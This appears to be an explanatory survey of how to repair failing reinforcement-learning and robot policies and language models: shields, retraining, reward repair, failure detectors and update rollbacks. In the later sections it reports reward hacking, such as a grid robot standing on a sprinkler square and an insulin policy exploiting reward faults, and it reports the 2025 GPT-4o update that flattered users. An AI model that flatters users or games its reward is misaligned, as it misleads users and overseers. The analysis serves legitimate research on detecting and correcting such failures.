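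| 1 | 300 | 600 | 500 | 6,000 | Shields |
| 4 | 1,800 | 2,760 | 2,240 | 6,300 | Shields |
| 7 | 4,200 | 5,460 | 4,340 | 6,600 | Shields |
| 8 | 5,200 | 6,480 | 5,120 | 6,700 | Constrained retraining |
| 10 | 7,500 | 8,700 | 6,800 | 6,900 | Constrained retraining |
| 11 | 8,800 | 9,900 | 7,700 | 7,000 | From scratch |

Fine-tuning is never the cheapest option here, but if the company already had the recordings, it would be the cheapest for four to ten failures. Without the charge for conflicts, shields would remain cheapest up to 29 failures. The case for starting again also depends on training the new policy in varied kitchens, since a policy trained only for the onion problem would be no better prepared for the next problem.

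The company can't know in advance how many failures there will be, so it has to decide again after each one, and it should ignore what it has already spent on patches. With ten shields in place, five more would cost $7,500, because each has to work with all the others. Starting again would cost $6,400 for the same five failures. A company with ten shields should prefer starting again to adding shields if it expects at least five more failures, whereas a company with none would have to expect at least ten.

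### Why later repairs can be harder

Repairs can conflict even if each one is right. Suppose one rule makes the kitchen robot chop a whole onion when there are no slices, and a later rule forbids it to use the knife while a child is in the room. If there are no slices and a child is present, the robot can't make the sandwich. Ten rules form 45 pairs that could conflict, and twenty form 190.

A network that has trained for a long time can also become worse at learning anything new. Researchers call this loss of plasticity. It differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it has already learned.

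*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated the effect with a long series of image tasks. In each task, networks learned to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses. The tasks did not get harder, so falling accuracy meant the networks were learning less well. They classified up to 88% of test images correctly in the early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did little better than a linear network, and some did worse.

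Another of their experiments compares continued training with starting again. A network learned to recognise five kinds of object, then ten, and so on up to 100, while still training on the old kinds. At each stage, the researchers also trained a fresh network on the same images. The older network did better at first because of its earlier training. After 40 kinds it began to fall behind, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower than the fresh network's.

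The problem was more severe in reinforcement learning. A simulated four-legged robot learned to walk with PPO on a floor whose friction never changed. Its performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed in every episode. Most units in its network had become dormant, meaning they hardly ever responded to any input.

Few deployed policies will go through 2,000 repairs, so the long series of image tasks is weak evidence about them. The network that learned 100 kinds of object is more relevant, because it began to fall behind after only eight stages. The walking robot collapsed even though its task had not changed, so a developer should also track a policy's total training time.

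A larger network may only postpone plasticity loss. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained language models on eight languages in rotation. After each rotation, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, measured how fast it learned, and discarded the copy. A model with 5 million parameters started to get worse at learning Vietnamese after one rotation, and a model with 83 million after seven. Every model up to 314 million parameters eventually deteriorated, and the delay grew more slowly than model size.

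A policy's age is not a reliable guide either. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that plasticity loss was strongest very early in training and that noisy observations made it worse. According to *AltNet* (2025), the precise cause of plasticity loss is still unknown, so researchers judge plasticity by performance. A developer can adapt the Vietnamese test by giving a copy of the old policy and a fresh network the same short training on the new situation. If the fresh network overtakes the copy, starting again is probably better.

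Some remedies renew only part of the network. Dohare and colleagues' continual backpropagation resets a tiny fraction of the least-used units at each step, and together with a mild penalty on large weights it kept the walking robot learning. But a complete reset of a unit is an abrupt change that can itself destabilise training. McCutcheon, Chatzaroulas and Fallah (2026), in *Calibrated Partial Resets*, therefore move each incoming weight $w$ only part of the way towards a fresh random value $\xi$:

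$$w \leftarrow (1-r)\,w + r\,\xi$$

A partial reset moves each weight a fraction $r$ of the way toward a fresh value, and $r$ is larger for units that contribute little to learning. With $r = 0.1$, a weight of 0.8 and a fresh value of 0.1, the new weight is 0.73. In one experiment, a simulated walking robot trained for 400 million steps while the friction changed every 20 million. Ordinary PPO eventually collapsed, but none of the 15 runs with partial resets did. A reset can still erase something the policy needs, so the developer has to test for regressions afterwards.

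Replacing the whole network temporarily lowers performance if the untrained network has to act, a problem *AltNet* describes for earlier reset methods. A company can avoid this by keeping the old policy in service until the new one passes its tests.

### The case for reuse

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) argue in *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* that researchers should normally build on earlier policies instead of starting from scratch. They used a newer optimiser and a lower learning rate to continue training agents that had almost stopped improving after 200 million frames of Atari games. After 20 million more frames, these agents matched agents trained from scratch for 400 million frames with the newer optimiser. The extra training took a few hours on one graphics processor, compared with a week for training from scratch.

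The twentyfold saving excludes the old agent's original 200 million frames, which is fair if that agent already exists. Suppose the kitchen company trained its old policy further in varied kitchens and achieved the same saving. Episodes and computation would cost $175 instead of $3,500, reducing the total from $6,000 to $2,675. If the resulting policy handled later failures equally well, this option would be the cheapest for six or more failures. Much of the benefit of starting again would then come from the broader training, which doesn't require a new network.

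Fine-tuning requires the old network's architecture, so Agarwal and colleagues also developed QDagger, which lets an old policy $\pi_T$ teach a new agent $\pi$ of a different design. The new agent minimises

$$L = L_{\text{TD}} - \lambda_t\, \mathbb{E}_s\left[\sum_a \pi_T(a|s)\log \pi(a|s)\right]$$

The first term is the usual Q-learning error. The second rewards agreement with the teacher, and its weight $\lambda_t$ falls to zero during training so that the agent can improve on what it was taught. (The published formula omits the minus sign.) On Atari, a larger network trained this way overtook its teacher within 5 million frames. When trained from scratch, the same network needed about 50 million extra frames, or 48 hours, to catch up. With a constant weight, the new agent soon stopped improving.

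In a simulator for steering stratospheric balloons, the old controller had trained at large scale for 40 days. No agent trained from scratch for 50,000 episodes matched it, and fine-tuning it gave the best result. The old controller had trained on a wider geographical area than the new agents, which probably explains part of its advantage.

Reuse worked less well on a simulated running humanoid. A fine-tuned agent got worse after 15 million steps, and Agarwal and colleagues suggest it may have lost capacity to learn. A new agent trained with a teacher learned faster than one trained without, but both ended at about the same level. The researchers were also trying to raise scores on an unchanged task rather than fix a failure, and they warn that reuse can carry undesirable traits forward.

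### When the reward was wrong

Starting again doesn't help if the reward itself caused the failure, because a new policy trained on the same reward will tend to learn the same behaviour. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, repair the reward before retraining. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, keeps the faulty reward and adds a learned correction $g$:

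$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r_{\text{proxy}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s')$$

Each round has four steps:

1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Record runs of this policy and of a reference policy, such as an older policy or a set of simple rules.
3. Ask people which run in each pair they prefer.
4. Fit $g$ to all the answers so far.

One of the test tasks is a small grid world where a robot should water tomatoes. A sprinkler square makes all the tomatoes look watered, and the faulty reward function rewards the robot for standing there. Suppose a run at the sprinkler has a return of 10 under this function, a run that waters three tomatoes has a return of 3, and a person prefers the run that waters the tomatoes. The method assumes that people prefer run 1 to run 2 with probability $\sigma(R_1 - R_2)$, where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the runs' returns. Under the faulty reward function, the person's answer has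 a probability of $\sigma(3 - 10) = \sigma(-7)$, or about 0.001.

A correction of −9 to the sprinkler run raises this probability to $\sigma(2)$, or 0.88. Adding 9 to the watering run would do the same, but then the robot might copy that run and ignore the other tomatoes. The training loss therefore discourages changes to the preferred run:

$$L(g) = L_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{agree}}\big[g(\tau_1)^2 + g(\tau_2)^2\big] + \lambda_2\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{disagree}}\big[g(\tau_{\text{preferred}})^2\big]$$

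Here $g(\tau)$ is the total correction to run $\tau$, and $L_{\text{pref}}$ is small when the corrected reward predicts people's answers. The second term keeps the reward unchanged where it already matches people's answers. The third term directs the correction to the run that people rejected.

The researchers tested the method on the tomato task, traffic control, pandemic restrictions and insulin doses for diabetes. After two rounds, it did much better than every competing method on all the tasks except traffic, where it matched the best one. This took 722 labels each for the tomato and traffic tasks, 3,042 for insulin and 12,482 for the pandemic. On the tomato task, a method that learned the whole reward from preferences still failed after 1,800 labels because it made the robot stay on a single tomato square.

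Even with these reductions, the number of labels remains high. At 30 seconds per answer, 722 labels take six hours and 12,482 take 104 hours. The researchers generated the labels from the true reward, so nobody spent this time answering questions. A more efficient way of asking might reduce the time. Each pandemic round compares each of 79 runs of one policy with each of 79 runs of another, which gives 6,241 questions. Somebody with consistent preferences could rank all 158 runs with about 1,000 comparisons.

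A repaired reward is most useful if it also works for policies that took no part in the repair. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained newly initialised policies on repaired rewards, and the policies reached near-optimal performance in traffic, insulin and pandemic control. Longer training improved the pandemic policy further, but the insulin policy got worse when trained for much longer than during the repair, presumably because it learned to exploit remaining faults in the reward. The researchers advise training new policies for the same number of steps as during the repair. The method also needs an initial reward that contains some useful information, since it failed on the tomato task when they started from a random reward.

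### Continual learning or occasional updates

A company can repair its robots' policies after they fail, or let the robots learn continuously. Behdin and colleagues favour continual learning wherever a trustworthy reward remains available. They compare the performance of a periodically retrained policy to the teeth of a saw, and expect an agent that keeps learning to avoid the repeated declines.

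Their strongest evidence comes from commercial systems. Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers, handles over 400 million requests a day and collects data for a new version in one and a half to two hours. It now shows 21% fewer suggestions, and users accept them 28% more often. Lyft's continually updated matching system added more than $30 million a year in revenue.

The main weakness is testing, because a company that updated its policy as often as Cursor does would have 12 to 16 versions a day to test. A poor code suggestion wastes a moment of a programmer's time, but a bad update to a kitchen robot could hurt somebody. Behdin and colleagues acknowledge that developers can test a fixed policy exhaustively before release, but answer that it will degrade anyway. That is a good reason to update the policy, but it doesn't justify skipping the tests.

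Occasional updates have the advantage that the policy in service is the one that passed the tests. Their weakness is the loss between updates. Suppose the daily loss from an ageing policy grows by $\delta$ dollars each day, and an update with all its tests costs $K$. With an update every $T$ days, the average cost per day is

$$\frac{K}{T} + \frac{\delta T}{2}, \qquad \text{which is lowest at} \qquad T = \sqrt{\frac{2K}{\delta}}$$

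With $K = 500$ and $\delta = 10$, the company should update the policy every ten days. If automatic tests reduced $K$ to 5, it should update daily, and if performance declined a hundred times more slowly, it could update every hundred days. The formula covers only gradual decline, so a sudden failure such as the missing onion slices still needs immediate repair.

The two positions differ less than they seem to. Behdin and colleagues accept that periodic retraining is a form of continual adaptation, and object mainly to having people decide when to retrain. Cursor's frequent releases could also count as periodic updates at very short intervals.

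### Editing a specification instead of the policy

Khandelwal, Yip and Sheth, in *Toward Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning via Editable Specifications*, propose to leave the policy alone when only the requirements change. The agent consults a readable specification at every step. It contains rules about when actions apply, hard constraints, and preferences such as avoiding noise at night. A shield enforces the constraints by removing forbidden actions and rescaling the probabilities of the rest:

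$$\tilde\pi(a|s) \propto \pi(a|s)\,\mathbf{1}[a \text{ is allowed}]$$

The best argument for this approach is that a new constraint takes effect at the next step, without any training, and anyone can see which edit changed the behaviour, whereas after fine-tuning a change may come from an accidental pattern in the new data. Enforcement works like the shields described earlier, and the new part is a single editable record of all the requirements.

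The main weakness of editing a policy is that it can't add a skill the policy lacks. Suppose a robot drives across a carpet with probability 0.90, waits with probability 0.08 and takes a detour with probability 0.02. If somebody forbids the carpet, the robot waits 80% of the time and takes the detour only 20%. Khandelwal and colleagues accept that a policy may act poorly after such an edit, and allow for limited fine-tuning to restore its performance. An edit also has no effect if the robot can't recognise what the words refer to, such as a carpet.

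Preferences are harder to edit than constraints. The proposal subtracts a penalty from the reward for each disliked action, but this has no effect on a policy that has stopped learning. The researchers also mention reweighting the allowed actions directly, which would change the policy's behaviour at once. They report no experiments, but propose measuring how well an agent performs immediately after an edit, how often it breaks the constraints, and how quickly fine-tuning restores its performance.

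## How are large robot policies and language-model agents repaired?

A developer can look up which entries of the kitchen robot's Q-table a repair changed, but nobody can do that for a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. One such model, Physical Intelligence's π0.5, has about 3.35 billion parameters. Exact weight repair was already difficult with 256 nodes per layer, so it is infeasible at this size. Rules are also harder to enforce, because a program has to recognise from the images that the vase is about to fall before it can apply "never knock over the vase".

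Developers therefore replace the exact parts of a repair with learned ones, such as a network that predicts failures. Four recent robot designs do this, but only FailPatch has results from a large pretrained model. The other three use smaller policies trained for a single task, so they provide less evidence about repair at scale.

### Blocking failures during practice

*Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, FARL, meant to prevent failures that a robot causes while it practises, such as breaking an object or pushing it out of reach. FARL trains three networks before practice begins. A task policy learns from successful demonstrations, and a recovery policy learns from demonstrations of getting out of situations that could lead to failure. A world model learns from successful and failed runs to predict what will happen next, including whether the robot will fail.

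During practice, the world model looks $H$ steps ahead before each action and adds up the predicted chances of failure:

$$C_H = \sum_{i=t}^{t+H} \gamma_{\text{risk}}^{\,i-t}\; P(\text{failure at step } i)$$

If $C_H$ is above a threshold, the robot carries out the recovery policy's action instead. Suppose the predicted chances for this step and the next two are 0, 0.1 and 0.5, and $\gamma_{\text{risk}} = 0.9$. Then $C_H$ is 0.09 + 0.405, or about 0.5, so a threshold of 0.3 would trigger the recovery policy. This works like a shield placed after the agent, but without a proof of safety, since both the danger predictions and the recovery policy are learned.

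The program assigns credit to the executed action, so the task policy learns from the recovery. Li and colleagues prove that this speeds up learning if safe actions are, on average, also better for the task. This condition is plausible for a robot that has to keep a ball within reach, but it fails when crossing a forbidden carpet is a shortcut.

In four simulated tasks, FARL had 43.6% fewer failure episodes on average than Uni-O4, which does the same kind of fine-tuning without protection. FARL still had between 879 and 3,393 failure episodes per task over a million steps. On a real robot arm, it reduced failures by 73.1% over 50 practice episodes per task.

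FARL also reportedly raised performance on the real robot by 11.3% over its own starting point. By the same calculation, Uni-O4 improved by about 15%, although it started lower and finished behind FARL on two of the three tasks. The evidence that FARL makes practice safer is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes the robot learn more.

Recording the demonstrations took a person 30 to 60 minutes per real task, including time spent deliberately steering the robot into failures. The count of failures avoided does not include these deliberate failures.

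Li and colleagues also fine-tuned the same simulated starting policies with three standard methods for constrained reinforcement learning, including a Lagrangian one. All three ended with far lower returns than FARL. On one pushing task, the Lagrangian method averaged 421, compared with 4,594 for FARL. The researchers suspect that the standard methods push a policy away from what it learned in pretraining, which would be a serious problem for constrained retraining of any pretrained model.

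### Learning from a failed attempt

*FAR* (Hao, Syed and colleagues, 2026) lets a robot try again after a failure. The arm returns to its starting pose, but the objects stay where the failed attempt left them. Between attempts, a short round of training makes the policy less likely to repeat its mistake.

The policy produces movements in chunks of eight actions. FAR first has to work out which chunks caused the failure, using a network $V$ that estimates how promising a state is:

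$$\Delta V_t = V(s_{t+8}) - V(s_t)$$

If the gripper knocks a can away, the estimate might fall from −2.0 to −3.5 over one chunk, so $\Delta V_t$ is −1.5. FAR attributes the failure to the 10% of chunks with the lowest $\Delta V_t$. It always selects 10%, even if the real cause was a single movement or bad luck.

For each blamed chunk $a^-$, the program samples 64 alternatives from the current policy. It discards those that are too similar to the blamed chunk or too far from it, and keeps the eight with the highest estimated value. Each of these, $a^+$, forms a pair with the blamed chunk, and training minimises

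$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\ell(a^-) - \ell(a^+)]\big)$$

The policy is a diffusion policy, which generates movements by gradually removing noise from random numbers. Its probabilities are hard to compute, so the formula instead uses $\ell$, the network's error when it removes noise from a chunk. A lower error means the policy is more likely to produce that chunk. Unlike PREFINE's loss, this one has no term for the original policy, so the small number of training steps is almost all that keeps the new policy close to the old one. Ten steps take up to three seconds, and performance fell when training ran for many more.

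FAR also adds random disturbances to the robot's movements during retries. On six simulated tasks, FAR succeeded 63.4% of the time with up to five attempts, while the original policy succeeded 47.0% of the time with one attempt and 59.1% with five. On a second set of tasks, FAR succeeded 70.9% of the time, and the original policy 52.2% with one attempt and 64.9% with five. Retrying without learning therefore accounts for about 70% of the improvement. On a real arm, FAR succeeded in seven more of 60 episodes than the single-attempt policy, a gain of 11.7 percentage points.

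An experiment on six of the simulated settings separates the parts of the method:

| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| Retry only | 68.3% |
| Retry with random disturbances | 72.0% |
| Retry with training on pairs | 72.8% |
| Full method | 74.9% |
| Full method without the better alternatives | 61.3% |

Random disturbances alone helped almost as much as training did, and the differences among the middle rows are within the spread between random seeds. In the last row, training only against the blamed movements, without indicating what to do instead, made the robot worse than plain retrying. On a door-opening task, success fell from 81% to 44%.

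### Calling a person

In *ARMADA*, Yu, Lv and colleagues (2025) use human help to repair the policy but try to avoid making people watch constantly. A failure detector monitors several robots and calls a person only when a robot is in trouble. The person then takes control and completes the difficult part, which provides more information than an emergency stop.

The detector compares the run so far with each successful demonstration. It uses optimal transport, a mathematical method for matching two sets of points at the lowest total cost. With $c_{ij}$ for the difference between step $i$ of demonstration $n$ and step $j$ of the run, and $\mu_{ij}$ for the weights of the cheapest matching, the failure index is

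$$\lambda = \min_n \sum_{i,j} \mu^{(n)}_{ij}\, c^{(n)}_{ij}$$

The comparison uses numbers produced by the policy's own image-processing network. (The paper defines $c$ as cosine similarity but presumably means cosine distance, since similarity would make identical images the worst match.) An alarm goes off when the index exceeds a threshold set from earlier successful runs.

By the time the alarm goes off, the scene may be beyond repair, for example if the robot has spilled a cup of marbles. The robot therefore goes back to the last step at which the index was at most a fifth of its current value. If the alarm goes off at 0.40, that is the last step at 0.08 or below. A person puts the objects back and shows the robot how to continue. The researchers then fine-tune the policy on the new recordings and the 50 original demonstrations.

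ARMADA was tested on pouring marbles, hanging up a mug, putting a mango in a drawer and folding a towel. After two rounds of fine-tuning, its success rate rose by an average of 25.9 percentage points. The fourfold increase claimed in the paper is relative to the gain from Sirius, an earlier method that needs constant supervision, and doesn't mean that the success rate quadrupled. The share of the work done by people fell by 23.3 points, compared with 8.8 for Sirius, although ARMADA needed more help at first because of the rewinding.

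The paper reports that the detector was nearly 95% accurate across the four tasks, but a separate comparison in it gives 94.5% for the marbles and only 80.2% for the mug. With those two figures, the average could be at most 93.7%, even if the detector were perfect on the other two tasks. On the mug, it missed 22% of failed runs and raised a false alarm in 18% of successful ones.

After the fine-tuning, the policy still often misjudged the mug's orientation or how deep the gripper sat on the cup. Yu, Lv and colleagues conclude that demonstrations alone can't fix such errors.

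### Patching a frozen model

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FailPatch*, leave all of π0.5's parameters unchanged and insert a small network just before its last layer. At that point, the model has summarised the images and the instruction in a list of 1,024 numbers, $h$. The new network contains eight small correction modules and a router, which either leaves $h$ alone or chooses one module $k$ to change it:

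$$\tilde h = h \quad \text{or} \quad \tilde h = h + \Delta h_k$$

FailPatch resembles Guan and Li's gated correction for cars, but changes the model's internal summary instead of its final output. It adds 17.3 million parameters, about 0.5% of the model.

A failed run doesn't show what the robot should have done, so FailPatch's modules learn usable movements from successful demonstrations. The router learns when to step in from recorded runs of the original model, 50 successful and 50 failed per task. A separate language model, GPT-5.5, uses images from each failed run to mark where the failure began. Its mark was within one chunk of a person's for 80% of the failed simulated runs.

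Training rewards the router for leaving $h$ alone before that point. After it, the program looks up the 20 most similar summaries from successful runs and takes their median, $s$. It scores each module by how much closer it brings $h$ to $s$, minus a charge for large changes:

$$a_k = d(h, s) - d(h + \Delta h_k,\, s) - 0.01\,\|\Delta h_k\|^2$$

Suppose a module reduces the distance from 0.9 to 0.6 with a change whose squared size is 5. Its score is 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25. If no module scores above 0.1, the router learns to leave the model unchanged here too. The method assumes that a summary closer to those of successful runs leads to better movements, which is likely but not certain.

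| Training | Learns from failed runs | Average success on four simulated tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 49.5% |
| Fine-tuning of all parameters on demonstrations | No | 52.8% |
| FailPatch's added network, demonstrations only | No | 49.3% |
| Reinforcement learning with PPO | Yes | 55.8% |
| FailPatch | Yes | 60.5% |

The demonstrations-only version is the fairest comparison because it uses the same added network. It suggests that nearly all of the gain came from the recorded runs. PPO also needed 12,800 new runs and about 20 hours of training, while FailPatch trained for about three hours on recordings, excluding labeling time. On a real two-armed robot, success rose from 37 of 90 trials (41.1%) to 52 of 90 (57.8%).

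The results depended heavily on how the failure data was used in training. The researchers also tried labelling every moment of a failed run as a failure and fine-tuning the model with those labels. Success dropped to 40.8%, below the original model's rate, probably because most of a failed run can be good.

### What happened to the robots' other skills?

| Design | What limits the damage | What the main results cover |
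|---|---|---|
| FARL | PPO's limit on each update | The task in training |
| FAR | Ten small training steps per retry; original demonstrations in later training | The same task |
| ARMADA | Original demonstrations stay in the training data | The same task, and towel folding in a new scene |
| FailPatch | A frozen model and a router that can leave it alone | The repaired tasks, in ordinary and altered scenes |

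None of these results shows how a repair affected other tasks. This matters less for FARL, FAR and ARMADA, whose policies had each learned only one task, although a policy can also lose the ability to handle some situations within a task. It matters more for FailPatch, because the simulated version of π0.5 had trained on 50 tasks before the repair and the main results cover only four.

While the patch is active, performance on the other 46 tasks depends on the router, which learned from the repaired tasks when to intervene. Even on those tasks, the signal it relies on is imperfect, since a simple classifier given the same summaries distinguished normal moments from failing ones with a balanced accuracy of 74%. On an unfamiliar task, the router could mistake an ordinary movement for a failure. Running the other 46 tasks with and without the patch would test this.

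Yu, Wang and colleagues tested every method from the same 100 starting scenes per task. The original model succeeded in 198 of the 400 runs and the patched model in 242, a net gain of 44. They could count some regressions by comparing these existing runs scene by scene to see how many of the original 198 successes the patch lost.

### Does feedback have to match the failure?

All four robot designs try to identify what went wrong in a particular run. In *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*, Aphale and Singh (2026) tested whether this run-specific information is necessary. Their agents are language models that control a simulated robot arm by writing short Python programs. When a program fails, the simulator resets the scene, and the model writes a new program with some advice in its prompt.

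In the main experiment, a checker sorted each failure into one of 14 types and looked up fixed advice for that type, such as an instruction to grasp the object before lifting. The researchers then replaced this advice with alternatives. Each version started from the same 252 failures at lifting and stacking cubes and had up to five retries.

| What the retry prompt added | Failures recovered |
|---|---|
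| Nothing | 68.3% |
| Advice matched to the failure | 85.3% |
| Advice for a different failure on the same task | 86.1% |
| One fixed piece of advice per task | 86.1% |
| The failed program and matched advice, with a request to edit | 21.4% |

Advice helped, but matching it to the failure made no detectable difference. Matched advice recovered 215 failures and fixed advice recovered 217. Aphale and Singh point out that this doesn't prove the two are equally good. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 6.7 percentage points in favour of fixed advice to 5.2 in favour of matched advice.

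The fixed advice also appeared to help when the model received it before failing. On 700 new scenes, the share of programs that worked at the first attempt rose from 19.3% to 36.9% when the prompt included the advice from the start. The wording of the request also changed, so the advice may not account for the whole increase. Within six attempts, the model solved 92.4% of the scenes with this prompt, compared with 89.6% when it received matched advice after each failure. This difference could be due to chance.

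Fixed advice is risky when the task changes. One template included the advice to grasp objects at the centre, which is right for cubes. On a task where the robot has to hold a nut by its rim, agents given this advice recovered from 82.5% of failures, while agents given no advice recovered from 97.5%. Van Waveren and colleagues' incorrect coffee rule similarly worked only in the kitchen it came from.

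These findings apply only partly to retraining. The language model's weights never change, so the experiment can't show forgetting, and deleting the advice restores the old behaviour at once. The two cube tasks also fail in only a few ways, so one piece of advice can cover most failures. In a household with many kinds of failure, a fixed text would have to be much longer. In an earlier version of the experiment, a prompt that combined all the relevant templates did worse than no advice.

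The experiment suggests that retraining studies should also test a policy trained on feedback from the wrong failures. Hao and colleagues ran a similar test, in which they blamed the whole failed run instead of selected movements. Average success fell only from 74.9% to 72.0%, so here too, most of the benefit did not depend on finding the exact mistake.

### Training a language model on its own mistakes

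Language models can also learn from failures through changes to their weights. *Learning from Failures* (Ren, Lou and colleagues, 2026) presents correction-oriented policy optimisation (CIPO) for mathematics and programming, where a program can check each answer. CIPO is a general training method rather than a response to one failure after release, but it includes an explicit defence against regressions.

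CIPO builds on a common method called GRPO. The model writes several answers to the same question, and each gets a reward $r_i$ of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training makes an answer more or less likely according to its advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If two of eight answers are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. An answer with a slip in the last line gets the same −0.58 as complete nonsense.

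CIPO adds a second exercise that puts one of the model's earlier answers into the prompt and has the model write eight new ones. A nearly correct answer is easier to fix than a hopeless one, so the results distinguish between the two. The exercise also trains the model to correct errors, which is useful in itself.

Some of the earlier answers in these prompts are correct, and the model might spoil them. CIPO therefore changes the reward for a new answer $y'$ to question $x$ that follows an earlier answer $y$:

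$$R_{\text{risk}} = R(x,y') - \lambda_{\text{risk}}\,\mathbf{1}[\,y \text{ was right and } y' \text{ is wrong}\,]$$

With $\lambda_{\text{risk}} = 0.5$, turning a right answer into a wrong one earns −0.5, while failing to fix a wrong answer earns 0.

However, this penalty may have no effect when combined with GRPO. All eight new answers in a group follow the same earlier answer, so if that answer was right, the rewards in the group are 1 and −0.5 instead of 1 and 0. Suppose six new answers are right and two are wrong. Without the penalty, the advantages are 0.58 and −1.73. With it, the mean falls to 0.625 and the standard deviation rises to 0.65, but the advantages are the same because dividing by $\sigma$ cancels the penalty. The penalty would matter only if the software normalises rewards differently, for instance across several groups.

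CIPO's second safeguard, a form of replay, doesn't have this problem. It tracks how often the model keeps correct answers correct, and puts more correct answers into the prompts when that rate drops.

Ren and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics and an 8-billion-parameter model on programming. CIPO generates twice as many answers as standard GRPO, so GRPO with 16 answers per question is a fairer comparison than GRPO with eight.

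| Test | Before | GRPO, 8 answers | GRPO, 16 answers | CIPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, average of six tests | 46.8% | 59.8% | 61.1% | 64.4% |
| Writing programs, average of two tests | 46.6% | 52.8% | 50.1% | 54.3% |
| AMC23 problems solved at least once in 32 tries | 97.5% | 95.0% | 92.5% | 100% |

In mathematics, CIPO leads the fairer comparison by 3.3 percentage points, though the paper emphasises a lead of 4.55. On a test of finding and fixing errors in other programs, CIPO raised the model's score from 60.8% to 65.0%, while standard GRPO reached 62.5%. The paper's introduction mistakenly gives this gain as 7.63 points, which is the gain on writing programs.

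The last row of the table may show regressions. AMC23 is a set of 40 competition problems, and the original model could solve 39 of them when given 32 tries at each. After ordinary training it could solve only 38 or 37, even though its average accuracy had risen. After CIPO training it solved all 40. With so few problems, these differences could be due to chance.

The researchers also had the mathematics model correct answers to questions outside its training subject. Its scores rose on symbolic and algorithmic problems but slipped from 49.1% to 48.7% on common-sense questions. Those tests don't cover other qualities users care about, such as tone or honesty.

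### Withdrawing an update

One of the best-known repairs of a released language model followed an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Users soon complained that the updated model flattered them and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI first changed the instructions that the model receives before each conversation, and within days it restored the previous version.

According to OpenAI, the update did well in its standard evaluations and in trials with users. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI did not test specifically for flattery before release. It suspected that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signals that had limited flattery. The update is a large-scale example of a hidden regression, because the measures OpenAI watched did not cover the behaviour that got worse.

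Restoring the old version worked because the update had caused the fault, but before the next update, OpenAI still had to fix the reward it suspected.
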